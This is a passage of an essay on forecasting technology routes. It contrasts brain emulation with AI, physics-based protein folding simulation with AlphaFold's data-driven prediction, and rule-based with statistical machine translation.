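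Zanichelli and colleagues count this kind of recording as one of the three core capabilities that emulation needs. It is not among the twenty capabilities in the 2008 roadmap, whose list begins with a preserved brain. Recording was therefore a hidden obstacle, but not a complete surprise, because Sandberg and Bostrom did list estimating each neuron's parameters as a task and noted that modellers lacked detailed electrical measurements of the worm. They left open whether a good enough scan could supply the missing values.

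That may still be possible, and work on mammals may depend on it, because nobody expects to record every neuron in a mouse brain in the foreseeable future. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning the relation between structure and behaviour in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying it to larger brains. If this works, nobody will need to record a whole human brain. But somebody first has to discover the relation, which is closer to an unsolved scientific problem than to an engineering task with measurable progress.

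### Simulated worms and flies

The best-known attempt to simulate a worm is OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011. Its builders had measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that carry current across a neuron's membrane, so they filled the gaps with values from other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, its neurons drive the body without receiving sensory feedback. It also can't follow a chemical trail, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn, all of which real worms can do.

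BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, connects the brain, the body and the surroundings in a loop, and it reproduces the worm's zigzag movement and some simple responses to what it senses. Simeon and colleagues (2024) left out the biophysics and instead trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict the worms' neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Even in worm research, some researchers have moved from assembling a model out of known parts to learning one from data.

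Modelling has worked better for the fly, at least for some behaviours. Shiu and colleagues (2024) set every weight in the equation above to $w_{ij} = gA_{ij}$, with a positive sign if the connection excites and a negative sign if it inhibits. They found the single constant *g* by trial and error and gave every neuron the same threshold and time constant. Although this whole-brain model is very crude, stimulating its sugar-sensing neurons produced activity that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced parts of feeding and grooming.

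Mineault suggests this worked partly because fly brains vary little between individuals and their wiring accounts for much of what they do. The equation may also suit the worm badly, because most of the worm's neurons probably do not fire spikes. The fly model is still far from a real fly. Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was silenced so that it would not interfere with feeding, and that the model did not fly, socialise, learn or sing.

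In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but that its synapses don't change with experience. It therefore falls short of the roadmap's milestone for invertebrates, which includes learning. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested testing for this by training an animal, scanning it, and checking whether the emulation remembers.

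Realistic walking is also weaker evidence than it looks. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) connected a worm's connectome to the simulated body of a fly. An artificial neural network, rewarded for fly-like movement, learned to translate the worm's motor neuron activity into movements of the fly's legs. The hybrid walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. A flexible enough network can evidently make up for almost anything wrong with the brain it is connected to.

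The same caution applies to the videos of virtual flies playing computer games that appeared after the male fly's map was released. Mineault found that most did not show a complete loop from sensation to movement. The creator of a fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber said the fly had been overtrained on one track and did not generalise to others.

### Does copying a brain require understanding it?

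Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues that people will not get far by copying neurons one at a time. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he says that modellers who don't know what a circuit is for cannot tell which details matter, or what is wrong when the simulation fails, so they will have to work out the brain's learning algorithms. But anybody who has those algorithms can use them to build a brain-like AI, without scanning a person or reproducing a lifetime of memories. An earlier post of his is titled *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Byrnes expects that even if a secretive project produced emulations first, its lead over brain-like AI would last a couple of years at most.

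His examples are mostly cases where a neuron's behaviour depends on something a modeller would not think to measure. In a suckling mother, the neurons that release the hormone oxytocin fire together in bursts every few minutes. Researchers knew exactly what these bursts looked like, but took decades to reproduce them in a model of the individual cells. The explanation involved chemicals that the cells release from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. When an animal learns to avoid a food that made it sick, neurons involved in the learning undergo chemical changes that last three to eight hours. An experimenter who considered only the previous few seconds would find the neurons' behaviour baffling.

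Byrnes also quotes a book on the history of neuroscience about a circuit of thirty-odd neurons in the lobster's stomach system that decades of work have not fully explained. He says he has not checked this himself. Sandberg and Bostrom had cited the same circuit more optimistically, as one of the few where models came close to the real circuit's complexity. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a model can be nearly as complex as a circuit and still not behave like it.

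In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes, Hanson explains why he thinks engineers can copy a brain without understanding it. He argues that the brain's main function is to process signals, and that evolution made it do so robustly. The parts of a cell that carry signals should therefore be largely isolated from the rest of the cell. Artificial ears and eyes already work on this principle.

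The researcher known as davidad, whose proposal prompted *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, similarly argues that much of the brain's biology isn't involved in thinking. People react quickly, and individual neurons must respond faster still, so chemicals only have time to drift across a synapse. Everything else involved in thinking must be electrical, and therefore happen at the cells' membranes. He still thinks there is about a 70% chance that the proteins in those membranes will be a serious obstacle, because there are many kinds and a scan would have to measure the amount of each kind at each location.

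The argument from speed is fairly convincing for a few seconds of thought, but much less so for learning, where slow chemistry has hours to act. Most of Byrnes's examples involve slow processes. The fly simulations fit this division quite well, since they reproduce quick responses but no lasting memories.

The worm doesn't settle the dispute. Byrnes counts it as evidence for his side because it has only 302 neurons and a complete map. Schons replies that modellers lack data because a crawling worm is so hard to record. The larval zebrafish may provide a better test. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish while it performed tasks, then scanned the same fish's brain, and they expected to complete its connectome in 2026. If modellers have both the wiring and the activity of one animal and still cannot reproduce its behaviour, Byrnes's argument will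 look much stronger.

Byrnes's argument has predicted the order well, but AI didn't arrive in the way it describes. Artificial neural networks borrow a crude idea of the neuron from mid-twentieth-century neuroscience. Large language models, which learn by predicting text, did not come from reverse-engineering the brain, and connectomes contributed very little to them. They were already in wide use when researchers finished the first complete map of an adult fly brain in 2024. Schons compares these models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers or muscles.

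AI developers applied fairly simple learning rules to enormous amounts of data, without copying the brain or working out how it learns, and they still poorly understand how the resulting systems work. Hanson was right that engineers can build a capable system without understanding it, but they did it first in AI, where he expected centuries of slow progress. Bostrom's suggestion that work on emulation would feed into brain-inspired AI also has little support so far. Most of the help has gone from machine learning to brain mapping.

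### Emulation after losing the race

Connectomics is progressing well, and its maps are useful even if nobody ever runs a brain on a computer. In the fly, for instance, they show a physical ring of neurons that acts as a compass, with connections that shift the activity around the ring as the animal turns. Emulation depends on connectomics but also requires knowing the neurons' dynamics, and it has progressed much more slowly.

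Schons first became interested in emulation because he hoped that AI systems built from human thought and behaviour would share human values. He is now less sure, given how fast AI is advancing, and mainly recommends emulations as scientific instruments. Researchers could try some experiments in software before doing them on living brains, for example in mental health, and could study how the firing of neurons relates to personality and consciousness.

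Some people still want emulations for AI safety. Supporters of davidad's proposal hope to run copies of safety researchers faster than the originals can think, and davidad believes this might be possible before 2040 with unlimited funding. Byrnes would also welcome a copy of a clever and kind person if nobody understood the copy well enough to modify it, since it would be hard to turn into something dangerous, but he doesn't think anybody can make one.

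On current estimates, emulation will not arrive in time to compete with AI. Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons in three to eight years. He suggests the 2030s for a mouse, at about $1 billion, and the late 2040s for a human, at tens of billions. These are his optimistic figures, and he says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. He doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much, because many of the steps involve handling tissue and chemistry limits how fast they can go.

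A human brain emulation would also be expensive to use for work. The first one would probably be a generic brain pieced together from many people's data, and Schons estimates that even a very simple emulation would need about 20,000 GPUs. A company that wanted a machine to do a job would have little reason to wait for one.

The two fields never had equal resources. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. With a fraction of that money, emulation would probably be further along, especially in scanning and tracing. But the funding gap is partly a result of how the two fields progressed. Most of AI's money came after its methods had started to work. Emulation attracted little investment in the 18 years it had a published roadmap, so the roadmap did not speed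 up the technology's arrival by drawing in investors.

The predicted date for a human emulation has hardly moved, from before the middle of the century in 2008 to the late 2040s in 2026. The two dates are not quite comparable, because the 2008 date was for when the computing power would be available, not for when anyone would succeed. The early milestones have slipped much more. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation, but Schons estimates that a good one is still several years away. Meeting the final date would therefore require the later steps to go faster than the early ones did. Bostrom's prediction that emulation would not succeed before about 2029 looks safer, since nobody is close to achieving it.

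## Was protein structure predicted by simulating physics or by learning from data?

Learning from data succeeded first. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network built by the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most single proteins in a blind contest about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. Physical simulation, the approach with the clearer plan, had reached this accuracy only for small proteins, most of which fold unusually fast.

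The plan to simulate protein physics resembled brain emulation, with atoms in place of neurons. But comparing simulation with learning from data is a better test than comparing emulation with AI, because both protein methods could produce the same output and independent assessors could score it.

### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty common kinds. A gene specifies their order, and the chain folds into a compact shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding a protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years, but reading its sequence is much easier, so biologists wanted to use computers to predict the shape from the sequence.

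*The Protein Folding Problem* (Dill, Ozkan and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes predicting a protein's final shape from explaining which forces determine that shape and how the chain finds it so quickly. A program could predict shapes correctly without explaining either.

The main reason to think that a protein's sequence contains enough information to predict its shape came from the biochemist Christian Anfinsen. After experiments on the enzyme ribonuclease, he proposed that a protein's natural shape is its most stable one and depends only on the sequence and the surrounding solution. If so, a computer could in principle find the shape by searching for the arrangement with the lowest free energy.

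Trying every possible arrangement would take far too long, however. Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, considered a chain of 150 amino acids with 300 rotating bonds. He used a figure of 10³⁰⁰ arrangements, which corresponds to ten settings for each bond. Real proteins fold within seconds, and he estimated that they have time to try at most about 10⁸ arrangements. *The Levinthal Paradox*, a University of Notre Dame lecture slide, gives 10¹⁰⁰ arrangements for a chain of 100 amino acids. At 10¹³ tries per second, the search would take 10⁸⁷ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

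Levinthal concluded that proteins don't search for their final shape at random. He thought short stretches of the chain quickly form stable local structures, which then guide the rest of the folding. He also doubted that the final shape has to be the one with the lowest energy, since any sufficiently deep energy well would hold the protein in place. That doubt matters less for a simulation that follows the chain's actual movements, because it should end up wherever the real protein does, and it needs to cover only the time the real protein takes to fold.

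### Simulating the atoms

Molecular dynamics does this. The program starts with the position of every atom in the protein and the surrounding water, calculates the force on each, moves them all a tiny distance and repeats. In symbols, it solves Newton's equation for each atom *i*:

$$m_i \frac{d^2 \mathbf{x}_i}{dt^2} = -\nabla_i\, U(\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_N)$$

Here $m_i$ is the atom's mass, $\mathbf{x}_i$ is its position and *U* is the energy of the whole system. The formula for *U*, called a force field, adds up the effects of chemical bonds, electric charges and the weaker attractions and repulsions between nearby atoms.

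The obstacles to simulation were computing time and the accuracy of the force field. Each step of a simulation covers about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so a microsecond takes a billion steps and a millisecond takes a trillion. Adding processors helps with a larger protein, but much less with a longer run, because each step can't start until the one before it is finished.

The force field has to be very accurate because the natural shape is only slightly more stable than the unfolded chain, by 5–10 kilocalories per mole according to Dill and colleagues. Small errors can therefore make a wrong shape appear most stable. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* adds that folding can amplify these errors because it rearranges the whole chain. In 2008 Dill and colleagues considered computing time a larger obstacle than the accuracy of the force field.

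Simulating physics had a clear roadmap, since researchers could track their progress by how long they could simulate a protein and how closely the simulated structure matched the real one.

In 1998 Duan and Kollman simulated a 36-amino-acid fragment of the protein villin in water for a microsecond, about a hundred times longer than any earlier simulation of a protein in water (*Pathways to a Protein Folding Intermediate Observed in a 1-Microsecond Simulation*). The fragment collapsed into a compact form, but Dill and colleagues note that this was still 4.5 ångströms from the experimental structure (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the size of an atom).

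IBM announced a much bigger effort the following year. *Simplicity makes for superfast computing* (Peterson, 1999) describes a $100 million, five-year project to build Blue Gene, a computer with about a million processors that would be 500 times faster than any that existed. It would first be used to model protein folding. University of Alberta's *Grand Challenges*, a slide that credits IBM, gives the target as a protein of 300 amino acids that folds in a millisecond.

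Even the planned machine would have been slow at this. According to Techglimpse's *IBM's Blue Gene exploring Protein Folding mystery*, a blog post that seems to repeat IBM's rough figures, a computer of that speed would need three years to simulate 100 microseconds, and so thirty years for the full millisecond. IBM did build very fast computers, but they did not fold the protein. Fitch, Rayshubskiy and colleagues at IBM reported that Blue Gene/L could simulate 43,222 atoms at 50 nanoseconds per day. At that rate, a millisecond would take about 55 years.

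The largest advance in simulation came from Anton, a computer that D. E. Shaw Research, a private company in New York, built solely for this purpose, with circuits dedicated to calculating the forces between pairs of atoms. *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton* reports that it simulated more than 15 microseconds of molecular motion per day, about a hundred times the usual rate on general-purpose computers. By late 2009 it had completed a run of just over a millisecond, while the longest published run on any other machine was 10 microseconds. The protein in the millisecond run had already folded, though, so the simulation showed how it moves, not how it gets its shape.

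*Atomic level characterization of the structural dynamics of proteins* (Shaw, 2010) also reports simulations in which proteins folded from a fully stretched chain. A small protein called FiP35 folded in 38 microseconds and a villin fragment in 68, both to within about one ångström of the experimental structure. An earlier attempt to fold FiP35 had failed because of its force field. Shaw succeeded with a modified one, although it made the simulated protein melt at a temperature about 40 degrees too high. Shaw also warned that success with these two proteins did not mean the force field would fold others.

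A year later, in *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues simulated the folding of twelve varied proteins with a single force field, in runs of between 100 microseconds and a millisecond. This was good evidence that physical simulation alone can find a protein's correct shape.

### How far was left to go?

The twelve proteins had at most 80 amino acids each, compared with 300 in IBM's target, and researchers had chosen them because they fold fast. Dill and colleagues note that folding rates vary by more than eight orders of magnitude, and many ordinary proteins take from milliseconds to seconds. At 15 microseconds per day, Anton would need 67 days to simulate a millisecond and about 180 years to simulate a second. Simulating a larger protein in more water would take even longer.

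In 2009, a forecaster could have extrapolated from the longest simulations, which had grown from one microsecond in 1998 to about a thousand in 2009. Another thousandfold increase over the next eleven years would have reached one second in 2020. But that growth depended on Anton, a special-purpose computer. Without it, the record had grown only tenfold, and at that pace reaching one second would have taken another 55 years, until the 2060s. The roadmap provided a clear measure of progress, but forecasts based on it could still differ by more than forty years. Neither forecast accounted for further problems with force fields, or for the fact that biologists wanted the shapes of millions of proteins.

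Dill and colleagues describe one shortcut, which simulates short fragments of the chain, keeps the stable ones and joins them into larger pieces. It came within 2.5 ångströms of the right structure for eight of nine small proteins, using 70 processors for six months. It failed on the ninth because the force field made certain attractions between charged groups too strong. Such methods could have brought the date forward considerably, so Anton's 180 years is not a strict minimum.

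### Structures on an industrial scale

Another approach, called structural genomics, aimed to make prediction mostly unnecessary. Proteins belong to families whose members have similar sequences and usually similar shapes. If laboratories determined the structure of at least one protein in each family, a computer could model the others by copying and adjusting that structure. This approach also had a clear roadmap, in which laboratories would choose a protein, produce and purify it, grow a crystal, and work out the structure from how the crystal scatters X-rays.

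The US National Institutes of Health pursued large-scale experimental determination of protein structures through the Protein Structure Initiative, which ran from 2000 to 2015. It originally aimed for about 10,000 structures in ten years. By 2010 its centres had spent hundreds of millions of dollars and produced fewer than 5,000. They automated much of the work, but many proteins are hard to produce in quantity or will not crystallise.

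Reaching 10,000 would not have completed the task, because a model copied from a distantly related protein can be badly wrong. In 2008 Dill and colleagues still listed improving on the best available relative as an unsolved challenge. They expected structural genomics to help with prediction, and it did, though largely by supplying examples for neural networks to learn from.

### Learning from evolution

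Researchers had used databases to predict structure for decades. By the early 1990s they were building models from related proteins and "threading" new sequences through known shapes to see which fitted best. Dill and colleagues wrote in 2008 that most methods combined physics with data, but the most successful ones relied heavily on known structures.

These methods worked poorly for proteins with no known relative whose shape had been determined. For those, the useful clue came from evolution. Two amino acids far apart on the chain may touch once it folds. If a mutation makes one bulkier, the protein may work badly until a second mutation makes the other smaller. The two positions therefore tend to change together across thousands of related sequences, and a list of such pairs gives a rough map of which parts of the protein touch.

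Simple correlations are misleading, however. If position A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also vary together without touching. Researchers dealt with this by fitting one statistical model to all the positions at once:

$$P(a_1, \dots, a_L) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i h_i(a_i) + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}(a_i, a_j)\right)$$

The model gives the probability of finding amino acids $a_1$ to $a_L$ along a chain of length *L*. The terms $h_i$ describe which amino acids are more likely at each position, and the terms $J_{ij}$ describe the direct link between the amino acids at positions *i* and *j*. The model can explain indirect correlations without large *J* terms for those pairs, so pairs with large values of *J* probably touch. By about 2011, researchers had shown that these contacts could be enough to work out a protein's overall fold if they had many related sequences.

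AlphaFold 2 learned much more from the same kind of data. Its input is the protein's sequence lined up with those of its relatives, along with known structures of similar proteins where they exist. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* describes the network's two main parts. The Evoformer works out evolutionary and spatial relationships between the amino acids, and the structure module uses these to place the amino acids in three dimensions. The network then feeds its output back in three times to refine the prediction. DeepMind trained it on experimental structures, so nobody had to write down how a pattern of mutations translates into a shape.

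### The contest results

The best record of progress comes from CASP, a contest that John Moult set up in 1994 and that is held every two years. Laboratories supply the sequences of proteins whose structures they are about to publish. Competitors submit their predictions before the structures are public, so they can't adjust their methods to fit the answers. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results.

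The main score, GDT_TS, is an average of four percentages:

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

$P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atoms lie within *d* ångströms of their true positions. For example, a model that places 70% of amino acids within 1 ångström and all of them within 2 ångströms scores 92.5.

Scores rose slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016, and *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* notes that difficult proteins remained intractable throughout. In the hardest category, proteins with no recognisable relative of known structure, the best group's median score was about 40 in 2016. The first version of AlphaFold reached a little under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median across all proteins in the 2020 contest was 92.4, which *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* places in the range of experimental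 structures.

The other groups were a long way behind. *Protein Structure Prediction* compares AlphaFold 2 with five leading competitors, using a different measure, the TM-score, on which a perfect model scores 1:

| Proteins in the 2020 contest | AlphaFold 2 | Best of the five others |
|---|---|---|
| Known structure of a relative, easy (22) | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Known structure of a relative, hard (28) | 0.91 | 0.75 |
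| Borderline (14) | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| No recognisable relative of known structure (23) | 0.84 | 0.61 |

Specialists had not expected this. Organisers and assessors met online in August 2020 to discuss the predictions of "group 427", whose identity they did not yet know. Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said the group was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow". One of the proteins was a cell-membrane receptor, a type that Dill and colleagues had listed among the remaining challenges. AlphaFold 2 scored about 80 on it, and the next best groups scored about 55.

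Specialists had not been especially pessimistic. In 2008 Dill and colleagues wrote that folding no longer looked like an insurmountable challenge, and that programs often predicted the structures of small proteins to within 2–6 ångströms. Thirty years earlier, they noted, prediction had seemed impossible. But despite this steady improvement, no one expected a jump of this size, even two years after the first AlphaFold.

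### Was the winning route really unmapped?

When IBM announced Blue Gene in 1999, learning from data clearly had no known path to predicting protein structure. Nobody could have listed the steps to AlphaFold 2, several of which depended on later inventions in machine learning. The case is less clear for 2008. CASP gave the data-driven methods a good measure of progress, and Dill and colleagues could list five weaknesses, including large proteins and protein complexes, but not how to fix them.

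In the decade before protein structure prediction succeeded, researchers had at most half a roadmap. By about 2011, they knew from co-evolution that sequences contained information about contacts between amino acids, and they knew that sequence databases were growing quickly. They could reasonably have planned to collect more sequences and extract better contacts. But they did not know how to turn imperfect contacts into a structure accurate to an ångström or two, and the hard proteins stayed out of reach for years.

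This case therefore counts against the claim that technologies with clear roadmaps arrive first, but more weakly than a simple contest between physics and machine learning would suggest. Someone classifying the two routes in 2016 might have called both partly mapped. The earlier the date of classification, the better the unmapped route looks.

The learned route also depended on a lot of planned work. AlphaFold 2 needed cheap DNA sequencing and the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. PDB-101's *Celebrating 55 Years of the PDB* credits the archive with enabling the rapid evolution of structure prediction. Contributors had been adding structures since it opened in 1971, almost half a century before AlphaFold 2 won. Laboratories doing fairly predictable work therefore made the unmapped route possible, although most of them were not trying to build a predictor. This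 differs from brain mapping, where machine learning helped the mapped route.

An unmapped route can therefore have a floor, meaning an earliest possible date. No version of AlphaFold 2 could have worked in 1980, when there were few protein structures to learn from and computers were far too slow. But nobody in 1980 could have named the earliest possible date, because they did not know that the method would need so much data and computing power. The floor claim holds here only as a claim about what forecasters can know.

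Protein structure prediction still depends on data. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) tested AI agents that write and run their own programs. The agents predicted structures reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, and much less accurately without it.

IBM committed $100 million to simulation, and Anton's team designed its own chips, so lack of money doesn't explain why simulation lost. Better hardware alone probably wouldn't have been enough in the time available. John Jumper, who co-authored the 2010 work on Anton's simulations, later shared a Nobel Prize with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind for AlphaFold, which succeeded by learning from data.

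### What is still unsolved in 2026?

For single proteins, the original goal is close to complete. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that competitors in the 2024 contest found the correct overall fold for every target. They still had trouble with irregular stretches and with proteins that change shape when they bind to another chain. Prediction also takes little enough computing to be used on an enormous scale. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open atlas, made with the tool ESMFold2, that greatly increases the number of proteins with a predicted structure.

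Protein complexes, which are groups of proteins bound together, are harder to predict. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30% of the complexes tested in 2024 were highly challenging, and each team got only about a quarter of those right. Antibodies attached to their targets were especially hard to predict. An antibody's binding site evolves within one person's immune system, so there is often no long record of matching mutations to learn from.

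CASP (2026) says the 2024 results suggested a "performance plateau". For the 2026 round, the organisers chose areas where deep learning had done badly: immune complexes, drug-like molecules bound to proteins, RNA and DNA, proteins with few known relatives, and very large assemblies. In 2024, deep learning was usually no better than older methods for RNA and DNA, and both approaches failed badly when there was no known similar structure to copy.

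The organisers presented the 2026 results in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of their models. Ranking first does not show whether the plateau has ended. Because the system combines existing kinds of predictor, it looks more like incremental work than another breakthrough like AlphaFold 2.

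Motion is a larger gap, because a predicted structure is usually a single still picture, whereas many proteins work by switching between shapes. In Anton's millisecond run, the protein moved between a few distinct shapes, and the switches were more than a thousand times slower than the small movements within each shape. The 2026 contest included a category for predicting such sets of shapes, which the organisers call a major area for expansion.

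Simulation is still useful here because it follows the atoms through time. Dill and colleagues list other questions that can't be answered from a static structure, such as how a protein adjusts when a drug binds to it, how it responds to acidity or salt, and how synthetic chains unlike anything in nature behave. Simulation also does better on their puzzle about how the chain reaches its shape, and the physicists would have won if the goal in 1999 had been to watch a protein fold. In Shaw's runs, FiP35 formed one particular hairpin bend first in every folding event, an order that nobody could infer from AlphaFold 2's predicted structure.

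Even for predicting protein motion, though, the two approaches are merging. Microsoft's BioEmu, a neural network that generates many plausible shapes for one protein, learned partly from more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics simulations. It can produce thousands of shapes in hours on a single graphics processor, far faster than a simulation could.

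## Did machine translation come from grammar rules or from statistics?

Both methods produced working translators, but grammar rules, the approach with a roadmap, did so decades earlier. By the late 1970s, programs built from dictionaries and grammar rules were translating Canadian weather forecasts and, much more roughly, Russian scientific texts for American analysts. Programs that learn from existing translations came into wide use only in the 2000s, but they, rather than the rule-based programs, went on to translate ordinary text well.

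### Writing down the rules

The historian John Hutchins traces the idea of a translating machine to 1933, when inventors in France and Russia independently patented mechanical dictionaries. But a dictionary alone translates badly. For example, the German sentence *Den Mann hat gestern der Hund gebissen* means "The dog bit the man yesterday", but replacing each word in turn gives "The man has yesterday the dog bitten", which sounds as if the man bit the dog.

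The rule-based systems that became standard deal with this in four stages. The program first looks up each word and works out its form. Here *gebissen* is the past participle of *beißen*, "to bite", and although *den* and *der* both mean "the", *den* marks the object and *der* the subject. Next it parses the sentence to find its grammatical structure. The dog is the subject, the man is the object, and *hat* and *gebissen* form a single verb. In the third stage, transfer, the program replaces the German words and structure with English ones. One transfer rule has to turn the German perfect tense into the English simple past, because English doesn't allow "has bitten yesterday". Finally, the program generates the sentence by putting the parts in English order and choosing the form "bit", which gives "The dog bit the man yesterday."

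The remaining work looked like a list because each stage could be extended separately. Lexicographers could add words, linguists could write more rules, and both could measure progress by the number of dictionary entries or the share of test sentences that the parser handled. They could also calculate how much work a new language would add. A system for *n* languages needs *n* parsers, *n* generators and *n*(*n* − 1) transfer components, one for each ordered pair of languages. Seven languages need 42 of these components, and nine need 72.

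### "Five, perhaps three years hence"

Georgetown University and IBM gave the first public demonstration of machine translation in New York on 7 January 1954. Their Russian-to-English program was a small experiment with 250 words and six grammar rules (Hutchins 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). One rule dealt with word order. Russian has *general mayor* where English has "major general", so a code stored with *mayor* made the computer look back for a matching code on *general* and print the two words in reverse order.

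Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reports that the New York Times ran the story on its front page the next day. In IBM's press release, Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" computers might well be converting meaning between several languages "in important functional areas". He was more careful than people tend to remember, since he did not promise to translate everything. But the demonstration used only six rules and sentences chosen to suit them, which was very weak evidence of how many rules a whole language would need.

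The best-known objection came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician who had worked on machine translation at MIT. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, asked how a machine could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children to play in. Readers choose the enclosure because they know roughly how big toy boxes and pens are. Neither grammar nor the rest of the story supplies this knowledge. Bar-Hillel concluded that a machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and he thought giving it one was absurd because there is no end to the facts it might need.

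Adding words to the dictionary does not remove this hidden obstacle, and may make it worse, because a larger dictionary lists more meanings for the program to choose between. Bar-Hillel (1960) still argued, in a longer survey called *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, that good translation was attainable in the near future if machines did only part of the work. He was not backing the statistical route either, since the same survey criticised researchers who overestimated what statistics could do. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) reported that a small but growing minority thought the field had reached an impasse and would not get out of it without "a radical change in the whole approach".

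In 1964 the US agencies paying for the research set up a committee, ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Labs. Its 1966 report found no shortage of human translators and concluded that correcting machine output was no cheaper than employing them. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It also printed recent output and remarked that the samples from 1954 were easier to read. That comparison favored the 1954 system, because its team had picked the sentences, while the later systems had to translate whatever they were given. But by then the government had spent about $20 million, and twelve years had passed since the demonstration. Most American funding stopped for more than a decade.

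### What the rules achieved

ALPAC was too pessimistic about how useful machine translation could be. Scientists at Euratom, the European atomic energy organisation, had been using the Georgetown program to read Russian papers since 1963, and those at Oak Ridge National Laboratory since 1964. Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project, founded SYSTRAN in 1968, and by 1970 the US Air Force was using its program to translate Russian technical documents. The output was rough, but an analyst could tell from it whether a paper was worth giving to a human translator. The European Commission bought an English–French version in 1976, and by 2000 its staff were using SYSTRAN to translate about half a million pages a year, for drafts and to get the gist of documents.

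METEO was much more accurate. A group at the University of Montreal built it to translate weather bulletins from English into French, and the Canadian weather service put it into daily use in 1977. The bulletins used short, repetitive sentences and a vocabulary of about 1,500 words, many of them place names. Ambiguous words like "pen" rarely came up, so the group could write nearly all the rules it needed. METEO eventually translated around 30 million words a year, of which human editors changed only a few per cent, and it stayed in service until 2001.

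The Montreal group then tried to extend its methods to aircraft maintenance manuals. These are also specialised texts, but they have a far larger vocabulary and long strings of nouns that the parser could group in many ways. The sponsors ended the project in 1981 because it would have cost more than human translation. The roadmap had worked for METEO, but that success was a poor basis for predicting how long the next item on the list would take.

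The largest attempt to follow the roadmap was Eurotra, a European Community project. In November 1982, the Community decided to build a prototype for all seven of its official languages within five and a half years. The prototype would cover a limited subject area with about 20,000 words per language, and the Community would contribute 16 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro). The addition of Spanish and Portuguese in 1986 raised the number of transfer components from 42 to 72. The project ran into the early 1990s, and the Community's share of the cost more than doubled. National governments also contributed substantial amounts.

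Eurotra trained a generation of computational linguists but never produced a system that the Commission's translators could use. Part of the trouble was organisational, since teams in a dozen countries had to agree on how to represent a sentence before they could connect their parts. They also kept revising the theory behind those representations. The plan had called for settling that theory early, but doing so turned out to require research.

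### Translation as code-breaking

The statistical idea is older than any of these systems. In a 1949 memorandum, the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested treating a Russian text as English written in a strange code. But nobody then had enough machine-readable text, and computers were far too slow. The idea came with no plan for carrying it out, and most linguists soon dismissed it.

A group at IBM that had worked on speech recognition revived it in the late 1980s. Suppose the program has to translate a French sentence *f*. It imagines that somebody started with an English sentence *e* and that a noisy channel garbled it into French. The program then looks for the English sentence most likely to have been the original:

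$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_{e}\; P(e)\,P(f \mid e)$$

The first factor, *P*(*e*), is a language model, which gives the probability that somebody would write this English sentence. The IBM group estimated it from counts of short word sequences in English text. The second factor, the translation model, gives the probability that the English sentence would turn into this French one. Estimating it requires pairs of English and French sentences that mean the same thing. The Canadian parliament had published millions of these pairs, because it issues its debates in both languages. The translation model can handle word order crudely, since the language model will give a garbled English sentence a low score.

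The parliamentary records show which sentences correspond but not which words do. The group's simplest model infers the word matches by repeated guessing. Suppose the only data are two pairs, *la maison* / "the house" and *la fleur* / "the flower". The program starts by giving each English word an equal chance, one in three, of producing each of the three French words. Within each pair, it therefore splits each French word evenly between the two English words. Across both pairs, "the" gets a full count of *la* (half from each pair) but only half a count each of *maison* and *fleur*. These counts total 2, so the program raises the probability that "the" produces *la* from one in three to one in two.

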